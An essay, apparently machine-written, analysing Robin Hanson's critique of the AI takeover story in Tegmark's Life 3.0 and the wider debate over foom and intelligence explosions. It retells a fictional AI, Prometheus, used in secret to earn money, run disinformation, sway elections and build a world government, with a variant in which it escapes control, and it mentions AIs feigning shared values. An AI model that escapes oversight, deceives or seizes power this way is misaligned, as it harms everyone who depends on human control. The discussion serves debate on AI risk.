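# Robin Hanson's "Tegmark's Book of Foom": a critique of the AI takeover story in Life 3.0

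## The takeover story in Life 3.0 and Tegmark's case for taking it seriously

*Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark's popular book on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), opens with a short story in which a company team builds an AI and uses it to take over the world. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University whose work on future minds Tegmark praises in the book, reviewed *Life 3.0* the same year in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. They disagree about whether one small project could build an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone else to catch up, and about how much to worry about that possibility.

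"Foom" is an informal name for a local intelligence explosion, in which one initially small AI project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. An intelligence explosion is a run of accelerating AI progress that begins when machines become good enough to design better machines. It works through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each version is better than the last at making the next. Hanson had already used the word "foom" in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the two and their colleagues later published as a book.

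Takeoff is the transition from AI below human level to AI far above it. It can be fast, lasting days, or slow, lasting decades. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Michael Bess (2020) calls these hard and soft takeoffs and treats a hard takeoff as the same thing as an intelligence explosion. The two are worth distinguishing because self-reinforcing progress that doubles only every few years is still technically an explosion, but it produces a slow takeoff and could be spread across a whole industry.

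Tegmark's characters take their plan from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine stayed docile enough to explain how to control it. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His premises leave open how much better each design is than the last, how long it takes to produce, and whether the gains stay with whoever built the first machine, all of which Tegmark's story specifies.

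### The Omega Team

The Omega Team works inside a profitable technology company, where colleagues regard its members as harmless dreamers. Its AI, Prometheus, is less capable than Good's machine. It lags well behind people in many areas because the team has concentrated on making it good at programming AI systems, expecting it to teach itself the rest later. Even at programming these systems, Prometheus starts out slightly worse than its makers, but it makes up for this with speed. In Tegmark's telling, it does thousands of person-years of work while they drink a Red Bull.

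The team launches Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 it has produced version 2.0, which is still below human level. Version 5.0 starts at 2 p.m. and far exceeds the team's benchmarks, and by nightfall the team has version 10.0. New versions arrive roughly once an hour all day, so the acceleration the team notices must be in how much each version improves on the last.

That evening the Omegas start making money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people did small digital jobs such as transcribing audio or labeling images. These jobs typically paid a few cents each, according to FlowingData. Prometheus 10.0 can do about half of the task categories acceptably well. It writes a small special-purpose program for each category, and the team runs these programs on rented Amazon computers under the names of fictitious workers. The team earns more than two dollars for every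 dollar it spends on computing. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team puts the money back into computing.

Money that doubles every eight hours grows by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 1.09, each hour, which is Tegmark's 9% an hour. A day holds three doublings, so the sum grows eightfold. At that rate a stake of $18,000 on Friday evening becomes $144,000 by Saturday evening and about $1.15 million by Sunday evening, a gain of roughly $1 million on the second day. Tegmark stops the process at about that point, because the team is exhausting the supply of tasks and cannot earn more than $1 million a day without drawing attention. The ceiling does a lot of work. Without it, $1 million would turn into $1 trillion within a week. (The real marketplace has since reached its end. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported the closure at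 a time when AI systems were taking over some of its simple tasks.)

On Sunday morning Prometheus is still a narrow system and cannot make a decent film. Tegmark says the skill takes time to learn, which is also why the director James Cameron could not make one at birth. Prometheus needs far less time. It read all of Wikipedia and a few million books on Friday, it gets through a two-hour film in about a minute, and after a few hundred films it predicts quite well how reviewers will respond. On Sunday night the team watches its first animated feature, which took most of that day's $1 million in computing to make. The boldest step in the plot is that an ability to design AI turns into an unrelated creative skill over a weekend.

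A streaming site opens the following Friday. Within a month it takes in $10 million a day, after two months it overtakes Netflix, and after three it earns over $100 million a day. A tenfold rise in two months means revenue doubles about every 18 days, some fifty times slower than on Mechanical Turk. The team is now selling to human viewers, who have to hear about the site and find time to watch.

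Physical technology comes more slowly still. Prometheus writes research reports, and the Omegas pass them to scientists and engineers at scattered sites, who each believe colleagues elsewhere wrote them. The pace depends on how quickly people can understand the reports and build what they describe. Within two years the team has better computer hardware than anyone has ever made, which it keeps for Prometheus. Companies the team secretly controls sell new batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots.

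After building their media business, the Omegas move into politics. Within a year of the launch, they own news channels around the world, which are free to watch, deliberately unprofitable, and earn trust through thorough local reporting. Where a country is divided, each side gets its own channel. About two years in, the Omegas begin using the channels to promote seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, free trade and open borders, chosen because together they weaken every existing center of power. Parties that adopt the slogans win election after election. The Omegas' companies then set up a charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget grows far larger than those of all governments combined, and which gradually becomes a world government.

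Tegmark gives no date for that last stage, though he later speaks of "many years," so the takeover takes far longer than the takeoff, which takes days. He attributes the delay to the Omegas' caution. They do not know how Prometheus's goals will change as it improves, so they keep it isolated from the internet and pass up some very profitable markets. In a variant later in the book, Prometheus escapes their control and takes over much faster.

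### What the story takes for granted

The team has several advantages at once. It keeps its work secret, even from its own company. It has a large private computer cluster and a stored copy of much of the web for Prometheus to learn from. No other group is close to matching it.

In his fourth chapter, Tegmark uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain why the computers and the data matter. A hardware overhang exists when a project has been compensating for poor software with a lot of computing power, so better software can improve performance many times over without new hardware. A content overhang is the equivalent for data. The early Prometheus can't use most of its stored web pages, but later versions can. Hanson's review says Prometheus manages without vast amounts of hardware, which contradicts the book.

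In Tegmark's account, self-improvement also depends on cost. If the first human-level AI cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work, it would make headlines but would not start improving itself, because human programmers would be far cheaper. Self-improvement takes over only after people have cut the cost well below a programmer's wage. The owner can then lay off the programmers and buy computing time, which cuts the cost further and pays for still more computing.

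He is just as open that the Omegas have no rivals. Their ventures make extraordinary profits only because the team has a monopoly on its technology. If several firms could automate Mechanical Turk tasks, competition would push the price of those tasks close to zero and nobody would double their money in a day. Whether a leading project could keep such a monopoly for long is one of the two central questions in the dispute.

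### Tegmark's reasons

Tegmark describes three steps from present-day AI to world takeover: someone builds human-level AI, uses it to create superintelligence, and then uses or unleashes the superintelligence to take control. He finds each step hard to rule out, but he calls the arguments for this "frustratingly vague and unspecific." He says he chose the most extreme scenarios, which are not necessarily the most likely, because people need to understand such outcomes well enough to take precautions unless they can convince themselves that they are extremely unlikely.

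The main reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that machines may improve much faster once they can design AI themselves. Tegmark borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and computer performance as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands and was flooded long ago, while social interaction is one of the peaks. Tegmark adds a tipping point at the level of AI design, above which machines can raise the water without relying on people. A machine past this point could acquire any other skill, from forecasting to building a robot factory.

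Tegmark compares this threshold to the computing pioneer Alan Turing's proof that a computer with a certain minimum set of operations can do anything any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Tegmark offers no proof and introduces his threshold as a way he likes to think about the matter. Like Turing's result, the threshold also assumes enough time and resources, so a machine could cross it and still need decades to learn a new trade.

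How fast things go after the threshold depends on two quantities that Tegmark again takes from Bostrom. Optimization power is the amount of good work going into making the AI smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of making progress. With I for the machine's intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, the relation is:

dI/dt = O/R

Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, O grows along with I, say as O = cI, where c is a constant. If R stays the same, intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling every (R/c) × ln 2 units of time. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly and there is no explosion. Tegmark considers rapid growth in O overwhelmingly likely. He leaves open how R will change, since Bostrom gives arguments for both a rise and a fall. The doubling time also depends on the kind of improvement. New software can take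 seconds or hours, while new hardware might take months or years.

Another of Tegmark's reasons is his suspicion that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the human brain. Evolution had to produce something that assembles, repairs and reproduces itself on little energy, and engineers face none of those constraints. He compares this to flight, where engineers built a working mechanical bird only in 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers flew. He uses this in the book to argue that ordinary engineering will reach human-level AI before anyone copies a brain into software. The argument lends some support to the idea that a good design is within reach, but it does not imply that one team would find it suddenly.

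Tegmark's case for a unipolar outcome, in which a single entity controls the world, rests mostly on speed. A team that goes from subhuman to vastly superhuman AI in days can act before anyone has time to copy its technology. If the transition took decades, because the key advances were small and far apart, other companies would have ample time to catch up, and many would probably keep some power, which would be a multipolar outcome. This reasoning is sound, but the case for a unipolar outcome depends on how likely a fast takeoff is.

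He also points to history, in which cells joined into organisms, people into villages, and villages into empires. Globalization has carried the process further, because better transport makes coordination over long distances more valuable and better communication makes it easier. Superintelligent AI would improve both transport and communication. He thinks a single world government would probably be stable even with present technology, in the sense that no party would gain by breaking away. He doubts that a balance of power among several superintelligences would last for millennia, because they might merge or the smartest might take over. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he adds that people who control rival superintelligences might be tempted to strike first. But he also argues that detailed central control would be wasteful, because signals need about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth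 and return, which is a long time for a fast computer.

Tegmark does not draw a confident forecast from this. He says there is "major controversy" over both the fast takeoff and the unipolar outcome, with well-known AI researchers on each side. He spends the rest of the chapter on slower takeoffs, multipolar worlds and the merging of people with machines. For every scenario he discusses, he knows at least one respected researcher who considers it a real possibility. He concludes that it is wise to be humble.

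Tegmark's practical advice is much firmer, and it comes from an argument about accidents. People have usually made technology safe by learning from mistakes. Fire extinguishers and fire departments came after fire, and seat belts and air bags came after car crashes. This works while each accident does limited harm. Tegmark argues that as technology becomes more powerful, it must reach a point where one accident could outweigh all the benefits, so safety research has to come before the first failure. Society already spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, he wants researchers to work out how to give it human goals and how to make it keep them while it redesigns itself. This advice applies even if a fast takeoff is improbable, as long as nobody can dismiss the possibility, but Hanson thought Tegmark had given little reason to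 put much weight on that possibility.

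## Hanson's review and the view of society behind it

Hanson had been arguing about foom for nine years when he reviewed *Life 3.0*. According to Overcoming Bias' *Sitemap*, he published the review after an August 2017 post on why foom matters and before two more posts on AI risk that year. The review is short and often sarcastic, and it relies on ideas about technology and society that he had explained more fully in earlier posts.

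### A company that improves its own tools

In November 2008, early in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson posted a thought experiment about tools, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Aiding can run in a circle, with A aiding B, B aiding C and C aiding A. When the circle is short and the links are strong, the whole set can improve quickly for a while, but these bursts usually run out. Hanson counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

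UberTool is an imaginary company that thinks it has found such a set of tools. It plans to spend millions improving them, keeping the main improvements to itself, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the company had even a tiny chance.

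The next day Hanson offered a real candidate, the American computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that spent years on the plan. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team unusually productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

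Yudkowsky thought UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He rejected farming as a comparison because it set too low a standard. He thought human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not because of the way early gains feed later ones and because of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity. He also did not see why AIs would build on their own gains any better than human tool-making teams do.

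Engelbart's tools helped his staff, but the staff still had to think of each improvement at human speed, whereas Prometheus replaces the staff. Engelbart's case is therefore good evidence about tools for inventors, but weaker evidence about machines that do the inventing. But Hanson's explanation of the failure could still apply to such machines, because if most improvements come from many people using a tool in many settings, a machine in a sealed room would miss them too.

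### Why foom would be everyone's problem

In the August 2017 post, Hanson argued that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now, although almost nobody was assessing how likely it was. He thought even Bostrom's book basically assumed foom.

In the typical case Hanson described, a small team finds a big innovation in its AI's architecture, meaning the system's overall design rather than its accumulated data and skills. The AI then becomes good enough to help find several related innovations, or it passes a size threshold beyond which larger systems gain abilities out of proportion to their size. Other AI teams improve much less in the meantime. The team ends up better than the rest of the world combined at one key task, which could be innovation or simply theft, and uses that advantage to take over. Hanson compared the team to the first one to build an atomic bomb,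 if that team had also had the resources to conquer the world with it.

Someone could expect machines to become far smarter than people soon, and an economy full of them to grow much faster than ours, without expecting foom. Hanson thought the distinction mattered because whoever builds an AI already has good reason to keep it under control. A builder who loses control loses the investment and may face liability and retaliation. Outsiders need to get involved only if one builder's mistake could overwhelm everyone else, as foom would allow.

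The only other major motive Hanson saw for work on AI risk was a wish to keep all future generations, human or artificial, under the tight control of the present one. Every generation so far has gradually lost control of the world to its successors, despite wills and contracts. Hanson thought preventing this would be very hard and not obviously worthwhile. If he was right about both motives, a low probability of foom would make work on AI risk much less valuable to society.

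### The argument of the review

Tegmark named his book after a stage in the history of life. Bacteria evolve both their bodies, which he calls hardware, and their behavior, which he calls software. Humans evolve their bodies but learn much of their behavior, and "Life 3.0" would be able to redesign both. In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson objects that the book contains little about redesigning hardware and is really about AI that quickly redesigns its own software. This is a fair description of the opening story, where Prometheus designs better computers only after new software has made it superhuman.

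Hanson then says that such a story needs a simple, general design that makes a computer much better at thinking before it is good at any particular task. One small team has to find that design, perhaps soon, and keep it secret. The improved machine then has to learn any specific job with modest amounts of data and hardware. The nearest precedent Hanson can think of is humans' ability to talk, reason and copy one another. That ability did not appear suddenly, and people took roughly a million years to take over the planet with it.

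All of these conditions have to hold together. If there were four, each with an independent one-in-two chance, they would all hold one time in sixteen. Hanson gives no such figures, and the conditions are not independent. For example, a very simple design would be easier for a small team to find, but also easier for a rival to find or copy, so the team would have more trouble keeping its lead.

Hanson finds five points supporting the scenario in a book of about 350 pages. One is Tegmark's suspicion that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the brain. Hanson sees no reason to give a suspicion much weight, and says related systems have not usually turned out that way. This is a reason to doubt Tegmark's claim, but it does not refute it. Hanson quotes Tegmark's reason but does not discuss it, namely that evolution worked under constraints engineers can ignore. He also appeals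 to past experience to answer Tegmark's suspicion that several superintelligences would eventually become one.

Hanson accepts that a team could stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow and kept it secret, but he points out that this does not make such a discovery any more likely. He is right, and his point weakens Tegmark's case for a single ruler, which depends mostly on speed.

Hanson's most direct rebuttal is that a slow historical trend toward coordination on larger scales is hardly a reason to expect one AI to appear and quickly take over. But Tegmark brings up the trend after turning to slower takeoffs, as a reason to expect power to end up in one place eventually, so Hanson has refuted a stronger claim than the one Tegmark makes.

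Tegmark's remaining support is a plea for humility, which Hanson lists but does not answer. This is the biggest gap in the review, because Tegmark's advice depends on that plea. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett compares the book's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists is reason enough to believe. On this reading, Tegmark only has to show that the danger is not negligible. Hanson shows that the book gives little reason to think foom likely, but he does not say how unlikely it would have to be before people could ignore it.

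He also overstates Tegmark's conclusion. According to Hanson, Tegmark thinks "we probably face extinction" unless people quickly find rigorous solutions to ethics, computer security and much else. Tegmark does want the ethical questions answered before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he doubts that humans would have a place in the future if they handed over control without those answers. But he is warning about what would happen if someone built one too early, and he does not predict that anyone will.

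### Where Hanson misreads the story

Hanson's summary of the first weekend is mostly accurate, including the four redesigns in the first five hours. But he wrongly says the takeover happens over "the next few months." In the version *Nautilus* reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, the Omegas don't start their political persuasion campaign until about two years after the launch, and world government comes later. Hanson does mention that the team could have moved faster if it had been less careful.

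This error makes little difference to Hanson's argument, because his main target is the sudden jump in ability, which does take days. If anything, the correct timetable helps him, since the Omegas have to hide behind shell companies for years. They also run a disinformation campaign because people have begun to speculate that they have a powerful AI. Tegmark himself writes later in the book that such a large project would be hard to hide from state surveillance even today, and he imagines armed agents raiding the company and seizing its technology. Hanson could have used this passage against the assumption of secrecy, but he does not mention it.

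The mistake about hardware matters more. Hanson overlooks the team's large computer cluster. He also writes that Prometheus learns its Mechanical Turk jobs without large datasets of previous performance on such tasks. He may be right about that, because the story mentions no records of people doing those jobs, but Prometheus can learn from its copy of much of the web. A machine with a large cluster and that much text is easier to believe in than one that learns from very little, so Hanson has made Tegmark's claim more extreme than it is. The cluster is also a difficulty for Tegmark, because few small teams could assemble one that large without attracting attention.

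Hanson also expects Tegmark to explain why a small team might find the crucial design soon, but Tegmark does not commit himself to this happening soon. He sets the story in the present-day economy for simplicity, and says in a footnote that most researchers guess human-level AI is at least decades away.

### Firms and states as a precedent

Hanson's review reflects a different view of how people live with things more powerful than themselves. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and Hanson considers them smarter too. In the August post he wrote that they nevertheless remain under control in most of the ways that matter. None has destroyed the world, small organizations survive alongside large ones, and outsiders can influence organizations through elections, boards of directors and voting stock.

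People manage this without approving each action in advance or knowing an organization's motives in detail. If a company seems to harm someone, they can accuse it and its managers of breaking the law. Those it has hurt can stop dealing with it. Others can punish it informally for violating social norms, and their associates will reward them for doing so. Political coalitions can exclude it and turn government policy against it. Hanson saw no clear reason why law, competition, norms and politics should stop working when organizations use advanced AI. He admitted that they sometimes fail, as in wars, revolutions and thefts.

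In the Omega story, all of these restraints fail. The Omegas' firms beat their competitors, their candidates win elections, and their community projects make people grateful. They also pay bribes and topple dictators by orchestrating coups, and nobody holds them to account because no one else has anything like Prometheus. Hanson would not dispute this. He wrote in August that the usual restraints might not hold a system that had become stronger than the rest of the world, and that safety could then depend more on its initial design. His comparison with organizations therefore shows why most people could leave the control of AI to its builders if foom is unlikely, but it cannot show that foom is unlikely.

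Even without foom, the comparison has a weakness, because organizations consist of people, who can leak secrets, resign or disobey. Tegmark points out that a human police force might refuse an order to kill everyone in some group, while an automated force would carry it out. A commenter on the review raised another problem, asking why a world with several superhuman AIs could not still end in total destruction. Hanson apparently replied that he assumes the usual case in history, in which one small part of the world cannot destroy the whole. The commenter called this a huge assumption, because complex systems such as human bodies are easier to destroy than to protect. Hanson, again apparently, responded that the assumption is common enough that an author who relies on rejecting it should say so. That is a fair demand to make of Tegmark, but it is not a reason to accept the assumption.

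### Waiting for concrete systems

Hanson concludes that society can mostly wait and deal with problems as they appear. His main reason, given in *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022), is that efforts to control something usually depend on its details. In the year 1000, nobody could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. A comment under the August post, also apparently by Hanson, adds that AI systems will start out weak and improve gradually, so people will be able to study real examples and use the friendlier ones to help control the rest.

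Tegmark's argument about accidents is a direct reply to this, since nobody can learn from a failure they do not survive. He mentions accidental nuclear war as a possible example.

Hanson is not convinced that technology in general needs more precaution than it used to. He calls nuclear power a particularly bad example because, he says, excessive regulation in advance has arguably killed it. This is a fair reminder that society may lose a useful technology by regulating it too early. But it does not answer Tegmark's point about the size of the possible loss, since a country can overregulate its reactors and still be right to worry more about them than about less dangerous technologies.

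His other answer is stronger. Even if there were a general trend toward greater danger, Tegmark's claim about AI goes far beyond it, because he thinks the first serious failure could kill everyone. Such an exceptional claim needs evidence about AI in particular. But the case for waiting also needs evidence, because it assumes that weak systems will be around long enough for people to learn from them. They would not be in a takeoff lasting days.

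### Smaller disagreements and other readers

The review ends with several side points. Tegmark had helped persuade more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers to sign a letter against autonomous weapons. Hanson thinks the letter's arguments apply to all offensive military technology, and that a ban makes sense only for a weapon that is both unusually harmful and unusually easy to ban. Tegmark cites birth control as evidence that human brains can overrule human genes, and Hanson replies that evolution will continue and may in time select against people who overrule their genes in this way. On basic income as a remedy for lost jobs, Hanson asks which level of government would pay it and whether that government could reach the assets that are still valuable once AI does most of the work. Tegmark worries that AIs we regard as our children might only pretend to share our values, and Hanson jokes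 in reply that his own children have never proved their loyalty either and that he will now demand it.

Commenters also disagreed about the book's emphasis. One comment, apparently by Hanson, says the book plainly does not give equal emphasis to foom, the loss of property rights and the gradual drift of values. A reader replied that Tegmark may have written more about foom because it was more fun or because he had more to say about it, not because he considered it the only serious danger. Another noted that Tegmark seems to reject likelihood estimates altogether, so nobody can infer them from the number of pages on each subject. The readers are right that page counts are a poor guide to what Tegmark believes, but Hanson can still fairly ask why Tegmark argues so little for the book's opening scenario.

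Other reviewers reacted differently. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, Keating (2018) found Tegmark's warning persuasive. The Publishers Weekly reviewer doubted the remedy more than the danger, because Tegmark calls for strong controls on AI while acknowledging that a superintelligence would be almost impossible to control.

One commenter on Hanson's review tried to explain his position with a parody of Good's argument, in which an "ultraproductive factory" can make any economic good. Since factories are made of economic goods, it could build a second factory, and the two could build two more. Whoever owned the first would soon own the world. The logic is valid, but real factories specialize, and one that made everything for itself from raw materials could not compete with an economy full of specialists. Growth does feed on itself, but across the whole economy. The commenter added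 that the comparison holds only if intelligence is also a complex system with many specialized parts. If it is a fairly simple process, the commenter said, one project probably could improve itself alone, and the fears about foom would be justified.

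## Can one general method make a machine good at everything?

Tegmark's story depends on intelligence being a fairly simple process. Prometheus gets better at designing AI systems, and the improvement then carries over to films, batteries and politics. Yudkowsky also expects there to be a general ability that someone can improve first and then apply to any task. His main precedent is the human brain, and he attributes its lead over the chimpanzee brain to a better architecture. Hanson doubts that there is a single general ability to improve.

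### Intelligence as a stock of modules

In a 2014 blog post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson described intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all of them better than people. But an average rises only when performance on particular tasks rises, and he thought both brains and computers do those tasks by combining modules that each handle one narrow part of the work. Evolution has filled the brain with well-tuned modules, and programmers have spent about seventy years building libraries of software modules. Because software breaks easily in new settings, programmers spend much of their effort writing modules that resemble old ones but work in a slightly different context.

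People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a single underlying ability. Hanson answers that the same pattern would appear if the modules varied independently. Suppose a brain has 100 equally important modules and each task uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tasks then share about 25 modules, half of what each one needs, so scores on the two tasks have a correlation of about 0.5 even though no general ability exists. The test scores fit both views, so we can't use them to tell which is right.

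If Hanson is right, a machine needs thousands of good modules to perform well across a wide range of tasks, and better versions of all of them to innovate much better than people across that range. He thought this was far more than a project the size of the first nuclear weapons or rocket programs could produce. He compared people who expect one project to do it to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

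Hanson also cited his own AI research, at Lockheed and then at NASA from 1985 to 1993, in which he never saw one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Getting many details right mattered more. This is one person's experience with much smaller systems, so it is weak evidence of what a new architecture could do on modern hardware.

A reader of the 2014 post objected that large gains sometimes come from rearranging what already exists. The shipping container, for example, transformed trade without anyone having to invent ships, trucks or ports. But ports still had to install new cranes, and shippers had to agree on standard sizes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies AI forecasts, Hanson made the general point that big ideas usually need many small matching ones before they work.

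### What students can and cannot show

In the Overcoming Bias review, Hanson also argues that students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at applying them elsewhere. A month after a lecture, many struggle with an exam question that differs slightly from what they heard, even when they badly want a good grade. If people learned the way Tegmark's AI does, they would spend their early years becoming smart in general and only then pick up particular skills.

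This is a reasonable warning against assuming that general ability comes first, but it does not establish a limit for machines, which can have larger memories, far more practice and a different way of learning. Hanson concludes only that Tegmark expects an AI to generalize far better than people do.

People are also more general than the exam example suggests. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chemistry or computer science, yet the same brain can learn both. A participant in a later online discussion of Hanson's views answered this point by comparing the mind to a toolbox. A person can build a wardrobe with saws, drills and screwdrivers, even though none of them is designed specifically for building wardrobes. A collection of narrow modules could be just as versatile, so human versatility does not rule out Hanson's account.

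### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the two sides got a concrete case to argue about. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they learned partly from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both jobs and learned only by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through likely continuations to improve on the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results, so the next search started from better guesses. AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version yet.

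In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge and specialized components, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond professionals' reach, and no program had redesigned itself to get there. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. He thought Hanson now had to assume that the real world contains knowledge that even very fast machines cannot absorb quickly, and he wanted people to treat the world's safety as depending on that assumption.

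Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data with linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most real problems still required complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity was usually harder than finding the right few tools. He disagreed that one last tool could make the complexity unnecessary, but accepted that neither view was easy to disprove.

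He also warned against counting only the days with big news. A large terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each quiet day is slight evidence that they are not, and over a long period the two may cancel out. In the 2019 interview he called AlphaGo a real jump, though no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He uses "lumpiness" to mean the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones.

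One participant in the discussion pointed out that earlier game programs had relied on complicated combinations of game-specific knowledge, and that AlphaGo Zero improved on them by removing that detail. It used one tool where they had used several. Hanson's reply leaves out this point, which was the most awkward one for him.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post wondered whether the method would work for chess. One doubted it, because chess rewards fast searching more than subtle judgment. Within two months, a version that DeepMind had trained for about a day beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. This showed that the method worked on more than one game. It did not show that the method made better use of its hardware than Stockfish did, because by the doubter's later estimate DeepMind's machine had about 5,000 times as much raw computing power. Each game also still needed its own training, and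 a network trained on Go could not play chess.

### A test that both sides could accept

Someone in the same discussion who leaned toward Hanson said two findings would move them toward Yudkowsky: a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence.

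It is hard to decide what counts as complexity. A neural network's design may fit on a few pages, but the trained network contains billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. One participant suggested measuring the size of the program. Another replied that the training data must also count to some extent, because otherwise a programmer could call almost any complicated program "data" and claim that only the simple machine running it was the program.

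Language models, which learn by predicting text, make this problem more pressing. About three years after Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under it, applying the same reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-3. He wrote that a simple, standard architecture with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialized programs without extra training for those programs' tasks, and that it had improved on its predecessor mainly by being bigger. He added that specialized systems were still ahead on many tasks.

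Progress since then has strengthened his case. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, created because models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. One model scoring that well across so many subjects is hard to reconcile with the idea that each subject needs its own hand-built modules.

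Mathematics has changed even more. In 2025 a reader who works with mathematics complained that OpenAI's o3 model got nontrivial proofs wrong at least 95% of the time. In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson thinks the singularity has begun, but because he still has to unload the dishwasher, he calls it "wildly unevenly distributed."

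If complexity means the size of the basic design, AI has passed much of the test Hanson endorsed, and his claim that architecture matters little looks wrong. But today's systems are enormously complex if we also count everything they have learned, and in that sense he was right that competence takes a great deal of detail. His argument against foom also depends on only many separate teams being able to supply that detail, whereas one training process now extracts much of it from text that other people have already written.

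Like Prometheus, language models have needed a great deal of computing power and text. But their general ability came from an immense number of particular examples. They did not first become brilliant in general and then learn particular skills from a little data.

### Where the generality runs out

Models are still consistently weak at some visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests them on 2,876 short visual questions, chosen because people can answer them, that cover seven kinds of perception, from reading text in images to visual tracking. It excludes ambiguous questions so that errors would reflect poor perception and not a misunderstood task. The models' weaknesses lend Hanson some support, because a single all-purpose ability that can handle expert-level academic questions should also handle questions this easy.

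The weakness does not extend to all visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can imagine how a scene changes. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, including questions about relative position, where it scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On simulated scenes, people beat all the base models. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's success depends on the kind of scene as well as the kind of task.

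AI progress also depends on whether a computer can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports on software engineering work that it can check. A computer can check a formal proof or test a piece of code, so a model can practice on many problems and learn from its successes, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable check for a business strategy or a political campaign, and the Omegas needed Prometheus to be good at both.

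### Byrnes and the missing simple core

The strongest recent argument for a simple general method comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who doesn't think language models are that method. In a pair of essays on "foom" and "doom" in June 2025, he argued that language models will never become superintelligent. He thinks developers make up for a missing "simple(ish) core of intelligence" with huge amounts of computing and laborious work on each task. To get a language model to run a restaurant, he would expect developers to collect the emails and files of successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practice in, whereas a person can just learn the job. Byrnes therefore agrees with much of Hanson's description of current AI, but expects a different kind to replace it.

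Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units running roughly the same learning process. The instructions for the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design produced farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes guesses that once researchers understand how it works, they could train a human-level AI on something like a single gaming graphics card. The jump would be sudden enough to cause foom even without recursive self-improvement.

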